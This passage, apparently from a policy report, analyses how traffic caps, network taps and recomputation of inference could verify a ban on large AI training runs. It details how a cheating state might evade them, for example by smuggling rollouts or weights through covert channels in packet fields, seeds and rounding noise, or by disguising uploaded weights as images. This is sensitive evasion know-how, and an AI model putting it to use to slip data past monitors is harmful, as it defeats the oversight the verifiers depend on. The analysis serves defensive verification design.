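The operator in this test did not try very hard to hide the training. A cheater could spread each exchange over the whole interval instead of sending it in a burst. For a model with 8 billion weights, an uncompressed exchange at two bytes per weight is 16 gigabytes, which would take over four hours to send at 1 MB/s. Compressed a hundredfold, it would take less than three minutes. The test therefore supports the claim that ordinary training is easy to tell from inference, but it gives much weaker evidence about how far a cap would slow a well-disguised run.

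The experiment was also very small, as the two researchers acknowledge. Production clusters often run a model on dozens of chips across many servers, and their traffic may look different. The monitoring software ran on the same machines it monitored, so a prover could easily falsify its reports. It took a reading only every 15 seconds, so a cheater could send short bursts between readings without being detected until the bursts showed up in the hourly total. A physical limiter would avoid this sampling problem because it restricts traffic whether or not anyone is measuring.

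At least one hardware prototype exists. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the engineering firm Amodo Design built a limiter in 2026 that works on each tray (a drawer of chips in a rack). It uses a data processing unit, which is a network card with its own processor. Because the card is a programmable computer, two rival states would probably want something simpler in the final version. The device would also have to hold back a lot of data. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, which covers a separate project, gives current speeds between racks as 100 to 800 gigabits per second, with 1.6-terabit links arriving during 2026. A 1 MB/s cap on a 400-gigabit link would cut its capacity 50,000-fold.

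A limiter also has to be on the only route out of the pod. Scher and Thiergart warn that 500 megabits per second, about the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for a pod to join a distributed training run. They suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* cites a progress report by Amodo that rates physical security as "not on track".

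### Training with less communication

Whether a cap can stop a determined state from pretraining a new model depends mostly on how rarely copies of the model can share updates during training. In the original DiLoCo experiments, a model with 150 million weights lost little performance when its copies trained alone for 500 steps at a time. Later researchers repeated this with a model of 1.1 billion weights. Scher and Thiergart report that this larger model did slightly worse than one trained normally when its copies shared updates every 125 steps, and worse still when they shared them every 500. Other researchers compressed gradients 117-fold without harming the result, but they were adjusting an existing model, not training a new one.

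The models have since grown. INTELLECT-1, trained with a form of DiLoCo in 2024, has 10 billion weights, and the more recent Covenant-72B has 72 billion. Covenant-72B's copies exchanged data every 30 steps, with each exchange compressed 146-fold. The run used about 20 copies, while a frontier run with one copy per rack could need hundreds or thousands. Its developers also didn't train an identical model in the ordinary way for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much the method reduced the model's quality.

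Scher and Thiergart allowed for progress of this kind when they chose their cap. They assumed that a cheater could exchange data a hundred times less often and compress each exchange a hundredfold, cutting traffic by a factor of 10,000. Training Llama 3.1 405B would then need 13.1 MB/s instead of the usual 131 GB/s. A cap of 125 KB/s would still slow that run about a hundredfold.

Clymer thinks developers could go further. He points to an experiment in which researchers got good results by training separate parts of a model for about 10,000 H100-hours each before merging them. One rack would take about four days to do that much work, and a cap of 100 KB/s would allow 36 gigabytes of traffic in that time. A gradient for DeepSeek-R1, compressed a hundredfold, is 13 gigabytes. If merging rarely and compressing heavily worked together at this scale, even the tightest of the proposed caps would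 hardly slow training.

That is uncertain, because nobody has published a frontier-scale run that combines the two. Merging every few days seems to work best when each copy learns a separate subject, and it might produce a weaker model than training on everything at once. But a state with a year to prepare could test this on smaller models in secret. From the published evidence, we can conclude that a tight cap would stop today's standard pretraining, but not that it would stop every method available to a state that had planned around it.

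All these methods require each pod to hold a whole copy of the model and the extra data needed to train it. If the model is too large for one pod, the operator has to split its layers (successive stages of calculation) among the pods, which is called pipeline parallelism. The pods then have to pass on intermediate results for every token. A token takes up about two bytes, but its intermediate result is a list of thousands of numbers. Scher and Thiergart calculate that with 5,000 numbers per token, a cap of 125 KB/s would let through 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression. By comparison, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B at 2.6 million tokens per second.

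### Traffic shaping

Lucid Computing's design is meant to force a cheater to use pipeline parallelism and to make that method even harder. It has three main parts. First, each pod contains only as much memory as it needs to run the largest permitted model, which Lucid assumes has 6 trillion weights. One rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips has about that much memory. Second, a limiter caps the traffic in and out of each pod at 1 gigabit per second. Third, a router sends every incoming request to a pod chosen at random, and the pods can't contact each other directly.

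Suppose an operator wants to use these pods to train a model ten times as large, with 60 trillion weights. Training takes more memory than inference because the machine must also store gradients and other working data. At 8 bytes per weight, which Lucid considers a low estimate, the model needs 480 terabytes. A rack has 30.5 terabytes, so the operator has to divide the model among 16 pods. Every intermediate result must then reach a pod that holds the next part of the model, but the router picks the destination at random, so only one result in 16 reaches the right pod.

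The cap would make the run about 375 times slower, and Lucid claims a penalty of at least 350. Without any restrictions, the run would process 12,000 tokens per second for each pod involved. Each token's results have to move between pods 30 times, 15 on the way through the model and 15 on the way back to compute the corrections. With fourfold compression, each result takes up about 8 kilobytes. Because of the random routing, the operator has to send each one 16 times on average. Running at full speed would therefore require 47 gigabytes per second for each pod, and the cap allows 0.125.

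Lucid hasn't built the system, and nobody has tried to break it. The penalty estimate comes from an appendix that Lucid says an AI model, Claude, generated. Its arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the operator could choose which pods sit behind which router, it could put all the pods holding one part of the model behind the same router, and every random choice would then be correct. The appendix estimates that this could reduce the slowdown to as little as 25 times. Lucid therefore wants auditors to assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly. The penalty is also smaller if the cheater trains a smaller model. For a model only twice the permitted size, the same formula gives a slowdown of roughly 75 times, if the calculation per token shrinks in proportion.

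The random routing would create extra computation for honest operators too. The next message in a conversation would usually go to a different pod, which would have to process the whole conversation again. Pods also couldn't browse the web or run code themselves, so developers would have to move those tools to machines outside. Lucid calls this the most burdensome requirement for developers, though it expects that modest changes to their software would be enough.

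Lucid's cap is also loose, allowing almost ten times the traffic that Scher and Thiergart thought a low-communication run of Llama 3.1 405B would need. The cap would therefore do little to stop many pods from using DiLoCo to train a model together if the model is small enough to train inside a single pod. At 8 bytes per weight, a rack has room to train a model of up to 3.8 trillion weights, more than five times the size of DeepSeek-R1. Lucid does not claim to stop such runs, or fine-tuning and reinforcement learning within a pod, and leaves them to a later system that would also recompute samples of the output. A tighter cap would help against pods working together, but it would also hinder the transfer of images and other large files.

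No traffic cap affects a pod that trains alone. At the speed Lucid assumes, one rack training alone would take about 40 days to perform 10^24 operations, the level at which the draft treaty bans training. A thousand racks could do this at once, but they would produce a thousand separate models, each trained with 10^24 operations. One rack would take 110 years to complete Lucid's example of a frontier run, which uses 10^27 operations.

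## Why reinforcement learning may escape traffic limits, and what would stop it

A traffic cap works best against pretraining, the stage in which a new model learns from a huge body of text. A state could skip that stage by taking a finished model and improving it with reinforcement learning, which needs far less communication. Clymer therefore concludes in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* that caps alone would hardly slow training.

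He imagines a state that has declared 95% of its chips and hidden the other 5% in secret data centers. The declared chips write and score rollouts, which is inference, while the hidden chips compute the weight updates. The hidden chips' cables have no traffic cap, so they can exchange gradients at full speed, and no gradient crosses a cable that the verifier controls.

New weights still have to reach the declared chips, and rollouts have to leave them. Clymer thinks a cheater could probably manage both. At 100 KB/s, a 3-gigabyte part of a model arrives in about eight hours. Developers normally update the weights every few minutes, but Clymer expects reinforcement learning to tolerate the delay. Getting the rollouts out is harder, because a verifier who reruns the declared model on the recorded inputs would notice that a different model wrote the answers. But AI chips don't always give the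 same result twice, so some honest answers also fail to match. He estimates this unexplained error at about 1% of output in current prototypes. A cheater could stay within that 1% and send out only the most useful rollouts.

### Three thresholds

For this to work, the declared machines must store undeclared weights, run computations with them and send out the results. Clymer sets a threshold for each of these activities, and thinks meeting any one threshold would probably make training impractical with current algorithms.

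The check on calculation requires declared inference to account for more than 95% of what the declared chips can compute, or of what their memory can hold. Suppose a state has 100,000 chips and has hidden 5,000 of them. If the check leaves 5% of the other 95,000 unexplained, the state could train on the equivalent of 4,750 declared chips plus the 5,000 hidden ones, or 9,750 in total. Without the check it could use all 100,000, so the check would cut its training to about a tenth of the speed. Making the check stricter would help less, because the state would still have its 5,000 hidden chips. The choice of 95% therefore depends on the estimate of hidden compute. If the state had hidden only 1,000 chips, most of the compute available for cheating would come from the unexplained 5%, and the verifier would want a threshold closer to 99%.

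To keep undeclared weights from being stored, verifiers would make the operator overwrite nearly all of the machines' memory every few minutes. The operator could reload the declared model at full speed, but undeclared weights would have to arrive over the capped cable, which admits only 6 megabytes a minute at 100 KB/s. A 3-gigabyte part of a model would take 500 minutes to send, and each wipe would delete whatever had arrived. For each part to arrive within a minute, a 100-gigabyte model would have to consist of about 17,000 independent parts. Clymer rounds this to 20,000 parts of 5 megabytes and knows of no work that has split a model so finely and kept it strong.

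To meet the threshold for output, recomputation must leave a covert channel of less than 0.01% of traffic. On a full 100 KB/s link, a 1% channel carries 1 KB/s and a 0.01% channel carries 10 bytes per second. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that rollouts for the reasoning models in Olmo 3, a family of openly published models, averaged over 10,000 tokens, or roughly 35 KB of uncompressed text. A 1% channel could carry one such rollout about every 35 seconds, and a 0.01% channel about one an hour.

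At 0.01%, the declared chips would be of little use to a cheater. In the example above, just 500 of the state's hidden chips could write about 50 times as many rollouts as the state could smuggle out from its 95,000 declared chips. The declared chips would be worth using only if the best of 10,000 rollouts were dozens of times more valuable than an ordinary one.

The limits on wipes and covert channels work only with a tight cap on traffic, as these sums for three of the proposed caps show:

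| Cap per pod | Enters in one minute | 1% covert channel | 0.01% covert channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 KB/s | 6 MB | 1 KB/s | 10 bytes/s |
| 1 MB/s | 60 MB | 10 KB/s | 100 bytes/s |
| 125 MB/s | 7.5 GB | 1.25 MB/s | 12.5 KB/s |

At Lucid Computing's cap of 125 MB/s, wiping memory every minute would barely hinder a cheater. Even the 0.01% channel would carry more data than a 1% channel does at Clymer's cap. A check on calculation doesn't depend on the cap in this way.

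### How much of training is reinforcement learning

The loophole is serious only if reinforcement learning can make models much better. Until recently, developers used little computing power for it. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 chip-hours for all training after pretraining and context extension, less than 0.2% of the 2.788 million total. But the 5,000 hours don't seem to include the training of the company's R1 reasoning models, which DeepSeek-V3 also learned from.

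The share has since grown, but estimates differ widely. For the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, which has 32 billion weights, about 8% of the chip-hours in the final run went to the last stages, mostly reinforcement learning. Cursor, a coding software company, reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it used more compute to refine that model than had gone into pretraining its base model. Cursor claims that 85% of the compute for its later Composer 2.5 went into "additional training and RL", but doesn't say how much of that was reinforcement learning. Nobody outside the company has confirmed either claim.

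Less is known about the largest developers. Industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) describe the leading companies as intensely focused on scaling up reinforcement learning, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still calls the stages after pretraining only moderately compute-intensive. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, says there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning, and thinks reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models. Greater efficiency would let a cheater get the same improvement from fewer chips.

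Counting operations also understates how many chips reinforcement learning occupies. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips reach 15 to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, reinforcement learning takes twice as many chip-hours as pretraining for the same number of operations.

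A small-scale experiment suggests that reinforcement learning's share of the training budget should keep rising as budgets grow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, for a model with 20 million weights, the best share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget increased, with the rest going to pretraining. With small budgets it was better to spend almost everything on pretraining, because reinforcement learning achieves little with a weak model. A state that already owns a frontier model has a strong starting point, but it might not be able to improve that model indefinitely without pretraining a new one.

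Reinforcement learning could probably improve a model a good deal. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes building a coding model from Kimi K2.5, an openly available model with about a trillion weights. In Cursor's own tests, the model's score on Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of command-line tasks, rose from 47.3 to 61.7. Part of the gain came from further training on code before the reinforcement learning began.

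Cursor's run also shows that developers can run the two halves of reinforcement learning on separate clusters. The company calculated corrections on a training cluster while other clusters in the United States and Europe generated rollouts. These other clusters had no direct connection to the training cluster and fetched new weights from ordinary cloud storage.

Writing rollouts is also most of the work, as Clymer assumes. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 reasoning model, Morrison and colleagues found that rollouts used 87% of the energy in the last stages. The chips that computed corrections were idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for rollouts. Clymer assumes that a cheater's hidden chips could process at most 5% of the rollouts that the declared chips write. If energy is a fair measure of work, the hidden chips could process at least a third, judging by the Olmo 3 figures. The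 size of the covert channel would then limit the cheater more than the hidden chips would.

### How many rollouts a cheater can discard

Developers can discard many rollouts, which are the model's attempts at a task, because the model learns nothing from them. GRPO, a common algorithm, takes each attempt's score, subtracts the average score of the group of attempts at the same task, and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. Suppose two of eight attempts pass, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass gets a value of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, they all get a value of zero, and developers can discard them without losing anything.

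Clymer cites *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (Xu, Savani and colleagues, 2025) for the limit on how many attempts can be discarded. Xu and colleagues generated large groups of attempts and trained only on the subset whose scores varied most, which for pass-or-fail scores means half passes and half failures. Keeping only the best attempts worked worse, since the model also learns from mistakes. When they generated 64 attempts per problem, results held up well until they kept four or fewer. Clymer takes this to mean that learning starts to suffer when only one attempt in 16 is kept. Xu and colleagues describe keeping as few as one in 16 as still viable, although they recommend keeping between a quarter and a half.

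The test used a single chip, a model with 3 billion weights and one set of school-level math problems, and some of the decline may have come from this small scale. Four rollouts are very few to learn from, however many were generated, whereas a state that kept one in 100 of a million rollouts would still have 10,000. But generating more rollouts for the same problem helped less and less, and about 64 was the best number in this setup, so a very large pool might not contain many more useful rollouts than a moderate one.

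Against today's recomputation prototypes, a cheater could keep only one rollout in 100, while the most selective ratio Clymer cites is one in 16. If learning breaks down somewhere between those two ratios, existing recomputation would already be accurate enough to stop this kind of cheating. Clymer's 0.01% threshold would mean keeping one in 10,000, which is 625 times more selective than the cited result. The threshold is therefore cautious, and a channel of 0.1% might be small enough.

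### How old the weights can be

Researchers measure a rollout's staleness by counting the weight updates made since the version that wrote it. If the hidden chips make an update every five minutes and a copy of the weights takes 8.3 hours to arrive, the copy is 100 updates old when it starts writing rollouts and 200 updates old when the next copy replaces it. The cheater could avoid staleness by waiting for each new copy to arrive before making the next update, but then a thousand updates would take almost a year.

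A short delay in updating the model that generates answers seems harmless. In *DORA* (2026), answers from a model one update behind passed 55.6% of the time, compared with 58.9% for the current model, but the gap disappeared among problems of equal difficulty. Harder problems take longer to answer, so their answers are more likely to be unfinished when an update arrives.

Longer delays do harm training with ordinary methods, but the delay at which the harm starts varies. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) found that, on a model with 8 billion weights, average accuracy fell for every algorithm tested as the number of updates per batch of rollouts rose from 4 to 16. In *GAC* (2026), ordinary GRPO collapsed completely at a staleness of 32. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that, on a model with 1.7 billion weights, GRPO did as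 well with 64 updates between copies as with 8, and did worse only at 128.

Differences in learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, may explain part of the disagreement. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both the learning rate and the number of updates between copies. Training stayed stable as long as their product was below a roughly constant limit. A run that can tolerate at most 16 updates between copies could therefore tolerate 160 only with a learning rate about a tenth as high, and the operator would probably need many more updates to make the same progress. A run that exceeds the limit can improve for a long time before it suddenly collapses, so a cheater might not learn of the mistake until late. These results come mainly from models with 1 and 3 billion weights, trained using plain GRPO without any correction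 for staleness.

Newer algorithms tolerate much more delay. According to *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026), old rollouts are still useful for training, and the collapse comes from a narrow class of corrections, which push the model away from failed text that it would now hardly ever write. The modified method in *GAC* scored 53.7% at a staleness of 16, against 53.8% with no delay, and remained stable at 32. The method in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* kept its accuracy between 46.3% and 46.6% with anywhere from 8 to 128 updates between copies. However, even at 128 updates between copies, a rollout was on average only about 64 updates old, while the cheater's would be 100 to 200 updates old. Delay can also slow learning without ruining it. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that runs which admitted older rollouts improved more slowly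 at first.

Cursor's practice suggests that fresh weights are worth some extra effort. The company sent new weights to its rollout clusters after every training step, and the clusters could switch to them mid-rollout. Because reinforcement learning changes a model only slightly at each step, Cursor could send just the differences, which came to a few gigabytes for a trillion-weight model. At 100 KB/s, 5 gigabytes would take about 14 hours to send, so Clymer's estimate of one delivery every several hours is reasonable even for a very large model. The differences that build up over 100 steps would presumably take longer, and even 5 gigabytes is hundreds of times too much to send between wipes a minute apart.

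The evidence that reinforcement learning can tolerate old weights is better than the evidence that it can tolerate discarding 99% of the rollouts. Most of the tests used math problems and models with 8 billion weights or fewer, and none combined long delays with heavy discarding. A method that copes with either one alone might fail with both, because a cheater who can keep only a few rollouts needs them to be as informative as possible, and rollouts generated with old weights may be less informative.

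### How long the thresholds would hold

Clymer estimates that, without rapid AI-driven research, developers would need at least a year to get around any of his thresholds, if they could at all. He thinks a year might be enough. If governments spend a year installing the checks, they will have been working on verification for two years by the end of the agreement's first year. By then, he suggests, they might be able to put general security features on the chips themselves. That is optimistic, since Scher and colleagues expect such features to take two to five years, before any retrofitting starts.

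His year is a guess, and developers may start with some of the work done. Companies already want reinforcement learning to work with old weights, because otherwise expensive chips sit idle while the slowest rollout in each batch finishes. Their ordinary commercial work on this problem produced the algorithms that tolerate delay. A state that expected an agreement could also start on the harder problems before signing.

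Clymer sees several directions that research could take. Developers might split models into thousands of parts of about 10 megabytes, small enough to arrive between wipes a few minutes apart. They might train specialists in separate subjects and merge them only every few weeks, or even do without gradients and improve models by trial and selection. They might also compress gradients far more than the hundredfold that researchers have managed so far. Clymer compares this to learning from tripping over a shoelace, where a video of the fall would be a large file but the lesson, to tie the lace, fits in one short sentence.

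He supports the comparison with a theoretical limit. In principle, a gradient can't contain more information than the training data used to compute it, and that data may be a million times smaller than the gradient. But a pod that receives only the data has to repeat the calculation to recover the gradient, so the operator would save no time by dividing the work among pods. A useful compression method must also take little computation to reverse, and the limit doesn't show that such a method exists.

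Developers could also make progress without any large training run. Clymer suggests they could train thousands of small models, each on its own rack, and send only the experimental results over the capped cables. Much AI research already consists of experiments. Morrison and colleagues found that 82% of the chip-hours for Olmo 3 went to development (trial runs, failed runs and comparisons) and 18% to the final models. They cite an estimate that final runs take 10 to 23% of research computing at three major AI companies.

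But these experiments would be smaller than Clymer imagines. He pictures each rack of about 100 chips training a model the size of GPT-3 (175 billion weights) every few hours. The smaller Olmo 3 base model, with 7 billion weights, took about 247,000 chip-hours to train, or more than three months on such a rack. The 32-billion-weight version would take well over a year. Experiments that finish in hours have to use much smaller models or stop training early, and findings from small models don't always hold for large ones.

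AI-driven research would be harder to stop with any of these checks. If the declared model is a good AI researcher, the developer can ask it to invent better training algorithms. Its answers would be genuine output of the declared model, so they would pass recomputation and count as declared work. They would also survive every memory wipe. Clymer says "all bets are off" if an agreement begins during an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. The year he hopes for therefore depends on how capable the permitted models are when the agreement starts.

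### Whether communication will remain a bottleneck

Clymer also finds it plausible that limits on communication would cause a major slowdown even then. Some skills have to come before others, so copies of a model that learn separately for weeks may waste effort learning what another copy already knows. Models also benefit from combining knowledge across subjects, and isolated specialists would lose some of that benefit. He says nobody knows yet how large the slowdown would be, and thinks it depends on the nature of learning itself.

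Research on staleness partly supports both sides. The limit that Song and colleagues found implies that delay does harm training, at least with plain GRPO. The newer algorithms suggest that better design can prevent much of that harm on small models. Neither result shows what happens in a frontier run, where a rollout can be hours of work on a large software project. Clymer points out that longer rollouts would help a cheater, because developers then update the weights less often anyway, so an eight-hour delay spans fewer updates.

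Clymer's premises suggest an experiment that could settle the matter, though he doesn't propose one. Researchers could run reinforcement learning twice with the same total computing, once normally and once under all the cheater's handicaps at once. In the handicapped run, 5% of the chips would compute the corrections, new weights would arrive as slowly as the cap requires, and only a fixed share of the rollouts would get through. Researchers could try shares of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Software on an ordinary cluster can delay weights and drop rollouts, so they wouldn't need taps or limiters. They would measure how much more computing the handicapped run needs to produce a model that is equally good at tasks it hasn't seen.

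If the run with 1% of the rollouts needed less than twice as much computing, Clymer would be right that caps and today's recomputation prototypes can't slow training much. If it needed ten times as much, verifiers could accept a looser threshold than 0.01%. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison with larger models and longer tasks to see whether the extra computing grows or shrinks. They should then give a skilled team several months, and the best available AI models, to reduce it. The team's rate of progress would be the first real evidence on whether the thresholds could delay training by a year.

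## Recording traffic and recomputing samples of it

A limiter counts bytes without reading them, so it can't distinguish the declared model's answers from rollouts generated by an undeclared model. To find smuggled rollouts, the verifier would record everything that crosses the boundary of a pod or a building, and later rerun the declared model on a random sample of the recorded questions.

Several groups favor some version of this. Harack and colleagues propose "digital perimeters", with devices that fingerprint the traffic of a whole cluster. Baker and colleagues list network taps among six kinds of evidence, though they warn that the strongest versions would need redesigned equipment next to the chips. With a recording, the verifier can check more kinds of rules than with a byte count, such as a list of permitted models. The verifier can also recheck old records as software improves, so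 a cheater would have to fool future tools as well as current ones.

### One question, from the customer to the verdict

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives a detailed design for the recording half. When a customer asks a chatbot how to clean rust off a pan, the question reaches the data center encrypted, and a gateway decrypts it. The tap sits just behind the gateway, on the only route to the chips, so it receives plain text.

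Each packet also carries addressing information, some of which the sender can choose arbitrarily, such as a port number. By choosing between two port numbers for each request, a cheater could send about 10 megabytes of hidden data a day at 1,000 requests per second. The tap therefore overwrites such fields with random numbers. Either government could hide messages in those numbers if it supplied them alone, so each commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the tap combines the two. The tap also holds packets for some milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also encode data.

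Next the tap computes a hash of the question, and later of the answer, and sends both to the verifier. Changing one letter of a text changes its hash completely, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the text. The verifier still knows nothing about the rusty pan, but the prover can no longer alter the record unnoticed. The prover keeps the text because the verifier may ask for it later.

A hash usually covers parts of several answers. In one example from the design, the tap makes one hash for every 150 packets, and each packet contains one token. If the first answer has 120 tokens and the second has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The prover keeps an index of which parts of the answers each hash covers. Hashing every packet separately would produce an enormous number of hashes, but with only one hash per month, the verifier would have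 to rerun a month of work to check it.

Some days later, the verifier picks a hash at random. The prover looks up the corresponding text and passes it to the sealed checking room, where machines belonging to each government and a third party work in parallel. They hash the text again to confirm that it is what the tap recorded. Then they rerun the declared model on the question and compare the result with the recorded answer. The only output from the room is "match" or "mismatch", so the verifier never learns what the customer asked.

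Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storing all this text for a year would cost less than 1% as much as the data center itself. They assume a data center with 100,000 chips that produces 200 million tokens per second and wraps each token in about 200 bytes of formatting. A year of output would fill 1,260 petabytes, or 45,000 hard drives costing about €22.5 million. Nearly all of it is formatting, which the operator could reconstruct later instead of storing. Under a tight traffic cap, the formatting would have to be added outside the pod anyway, since 6,200 tokens per second at 200 bytes each is 1.2 MB/s.

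### Where the taps go

Taps are cheapest where a building connects to the outside. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a unit of 256 chips sends out less than 1 gigabit per second, which an ordinary network card could handle. Even with 100 times the traffic he expects, the parts for taps at a 200,000-chip data center would cost about $885,000, or roughly 0.01% of the $9.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates xAI's Colossus 1 data center cost.

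But these taps record only what enters and leaves the building. Thousands of racks inside could train a model together, and verifiers could detect it only when somebody tried to take the trained model out. To verify a training ban, verifiers would have to put the boundary around each pod, as with traffic caps, or also tap the fast cables between racks. Those cables carry too much data to record in full, but Cankaya thinks verifiers could sample it at random, with optical taps that cost 0.2 to 1.5% as much as the data center. Google links more than 9,000 of its own AI chips in a single pod, so taps between pods could miss an entire frontier training run.

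Recording also restricts incoming data much less than outgoing data. Customers can send anything, so a prover could pose as its own customer and upload new weights disguised as a batch of images. The declared model would respond to the images normally, and its response would pass recomputation. Cankaya and colleagues put no limit on this channel and leave it to future work. A traffic cap would slow such an upload however it was disguised, which is a good reason to use both methods together.

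### How many samples are enough

Suppose a share *p* of the records is false, and the verifier checks *n* records chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 0.1% of the records are false, each check has a 99.9% chance of missing them. The chance that 3,000 checks all miss is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. If all 3,000 checks come out clean, the verifier can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the records are false. To lower that bound to 0.01%, it needs about 30,000 clean checks. As a rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that at most a fraction *p* of the records are false takes about 3/*p* clean checks.

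The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so a data center that answers a billion questions a day needs no more checks than one that answers ten million. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that checking 32,000 conversations of 6,000 tokens each, with a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, would take about 3.8 × 10^19 operations. A single H100 could do this in a day or two. It is about 0.01% of the computing needed for a day's traffic at OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many models.

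The checks have to happen soon after the recording, while there is still time to stop a forbidden run. The prover must not be able to guess which records the verifier will pick, which is why the tap sends the hashes first. The check must also reject every false record and accept every true one.

That last condition causes the most trouble. Suppose 1% of honest answers fail to match. In 10,000 checks of an honest data center, the verifier would find about 100 mismatches and have to accept them. A cheater could then set up its machines so that its genuine answers always matched, and replace 1% of the output with smuggled data. The verifier would again find about 100 mismatches. Checking a million records would measure the 1% more precisely, but wouldn't show whether it came from chance or cheating.

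The covert channel therefore stays at 1% no matter how many samples the verifier takes, but Clymer's threshold for stopping reinforcement learning is 0.01%. To reach it, engineers have to find out what causes the mismatches that occur even without cheating, and remove them.

### Why the same question gives different answers

Language models choose each token partly at random. The random numbers come from a generator that starts from a number called a seed, and anyone who uses the same seed gets the same random numbers. The prover therefore has to log the seed, but must not be allowed to choose it. A prover that tried about a thousand seeds for one question, and sent the answer that suited it, could hide around ten bits of information in that choice. The two governments could instead generate the seeds jointly, as they do the random numbers for the packets.

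Even with the same seed, answers can differ without any mistake, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can change the rounded result. For example, a machine that keeps only three digits might add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

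An AI chip adds up thousands of products for each number it computes, and splits the work among many small units to save time. The order of the additions depends on the type of chip, the software version and how many chips share the model. It also depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip handles at once. The same question can therefore give slightly different numbers depending on how busy the chip is.

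These differences matter when two tokens are almost tied. If the model's score for "yes", including its random part, is 2.40 and its score for "no" is 2.39, a rounding difference of 0.02 can change the answer to "no", and everything the model writes afterward may change too. When Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave one large model the same prompt 1,000 times with its random choices switched off, the model produced 80 different texts.

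A checker can keep one flipped token from affecting the rest of the comparison by feeding the recorded text to the model and computing, at each position, which token the model would have chosen next. Because the text is already complete, the machine can process many positions at once, so checking takes less computing time than generating the answer did.

Engineers can eliminate the differences by fixing the order of the additions, so that batch size no longer affects the result. An early version slowed the chips by about 20%. The Chinese company DeepSeek did the same for its V4 model and claims that it lost very little speed. Alternatively, the operator can let the order vary and log the conditions that determine it. Most of these conditions stay the same for weeks, so the operator would mainly need to record the batch size, a single number for each step of the calculation.

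Cankaya tested the second approach on several types of Nvidia chip with unmodified software. When he kept the chip type, software, number format and division of work the same, repeated runs agreed to the last bit. The number of other requests in a batch often affected the result, but their content never did. However, repeated runs could differ for some models stored in a compressed number format, whose software adds partial sums in whatever order they arrive. One of them, Kimi-K2-Thinking, never became repeatable in his tests.

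Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how several Nvidia chips round numbers. It exactly reproduced the computations of a model with 4 billion weights, including all 71 million intermediate values in one test. A verifier could therefore check an answer from an Nvidia chip without owning one. The program is slow, but Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of processors would be enough to check random samples.

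Rounding can also help the verifier detect hidden requests. If an operator secretly adds its own requests to a batch, the rounding of the declared answers may change and no longer match the logged batch size. This works only some of the time, because neighboring batch sizes sometimes gave identical results, and batch size did not affect the processing of prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. If the operator uses software that fixes the order of the additions, rounding no longer provides this evidence. Negotiators would have to choose between the simpler checks that such software allows and the extra evidence of hidden work.

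### How close the tests come to 0.01%

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that allows for some rounding differences. The checker uses the same seed as the operator and measures how far each recorded token was from being the one the checker would choose. This distance is small for a near tie and large for a token that the model would hardly ever have picked. On models with 8 to 30 billion weights, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

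A cheater could hide less data in the remaining 2% or less of tokens than that share suggests. Where the operator and the checker disagreed, there were usually only two or three candidates for the token, so a cheater could hide one or two bits there, compared with about 17 bits if the token could be any in a vocabulary of 150,000.

When Karvonen and colleagues slightly changed how a model ran, more than 95% of tokens often still matched. They needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect the subtler changes reliably. A model only a few training updates away from the declared one might match just as closely, but a typical rollout of 10,000 tokens would probably be long enough to detect it. Detection was harder when the operator and the checker used different chips, and the simplest version of the test then missed some of the smallest changes to the largest model.

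They also tried comparing the model's internal values, which is much more sensitive. This detected a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from only two tokens, while comparing the text took up to about 300. But matching internal values show only that the declared model could have processed the text. A cheater could write any text, run the declared model over it and submit the genuine values. So even a verifier that can reproduce every internal value exactly must also check the choice of tokens against the seed.

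Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) studied the covert channel directly in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, asking how much of a stolen model an attacker could hide in ordinary answers. From their results, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that less than 0.5% of the possible information gets through, or about 0.1 bits per token. That is 50 times Clymer's threshold. A full 100 KB/s link would leak 500 bytes per second at that rate, enough to carry one uncompressed rollout every 70 seconds. In the worst case, a data center with 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

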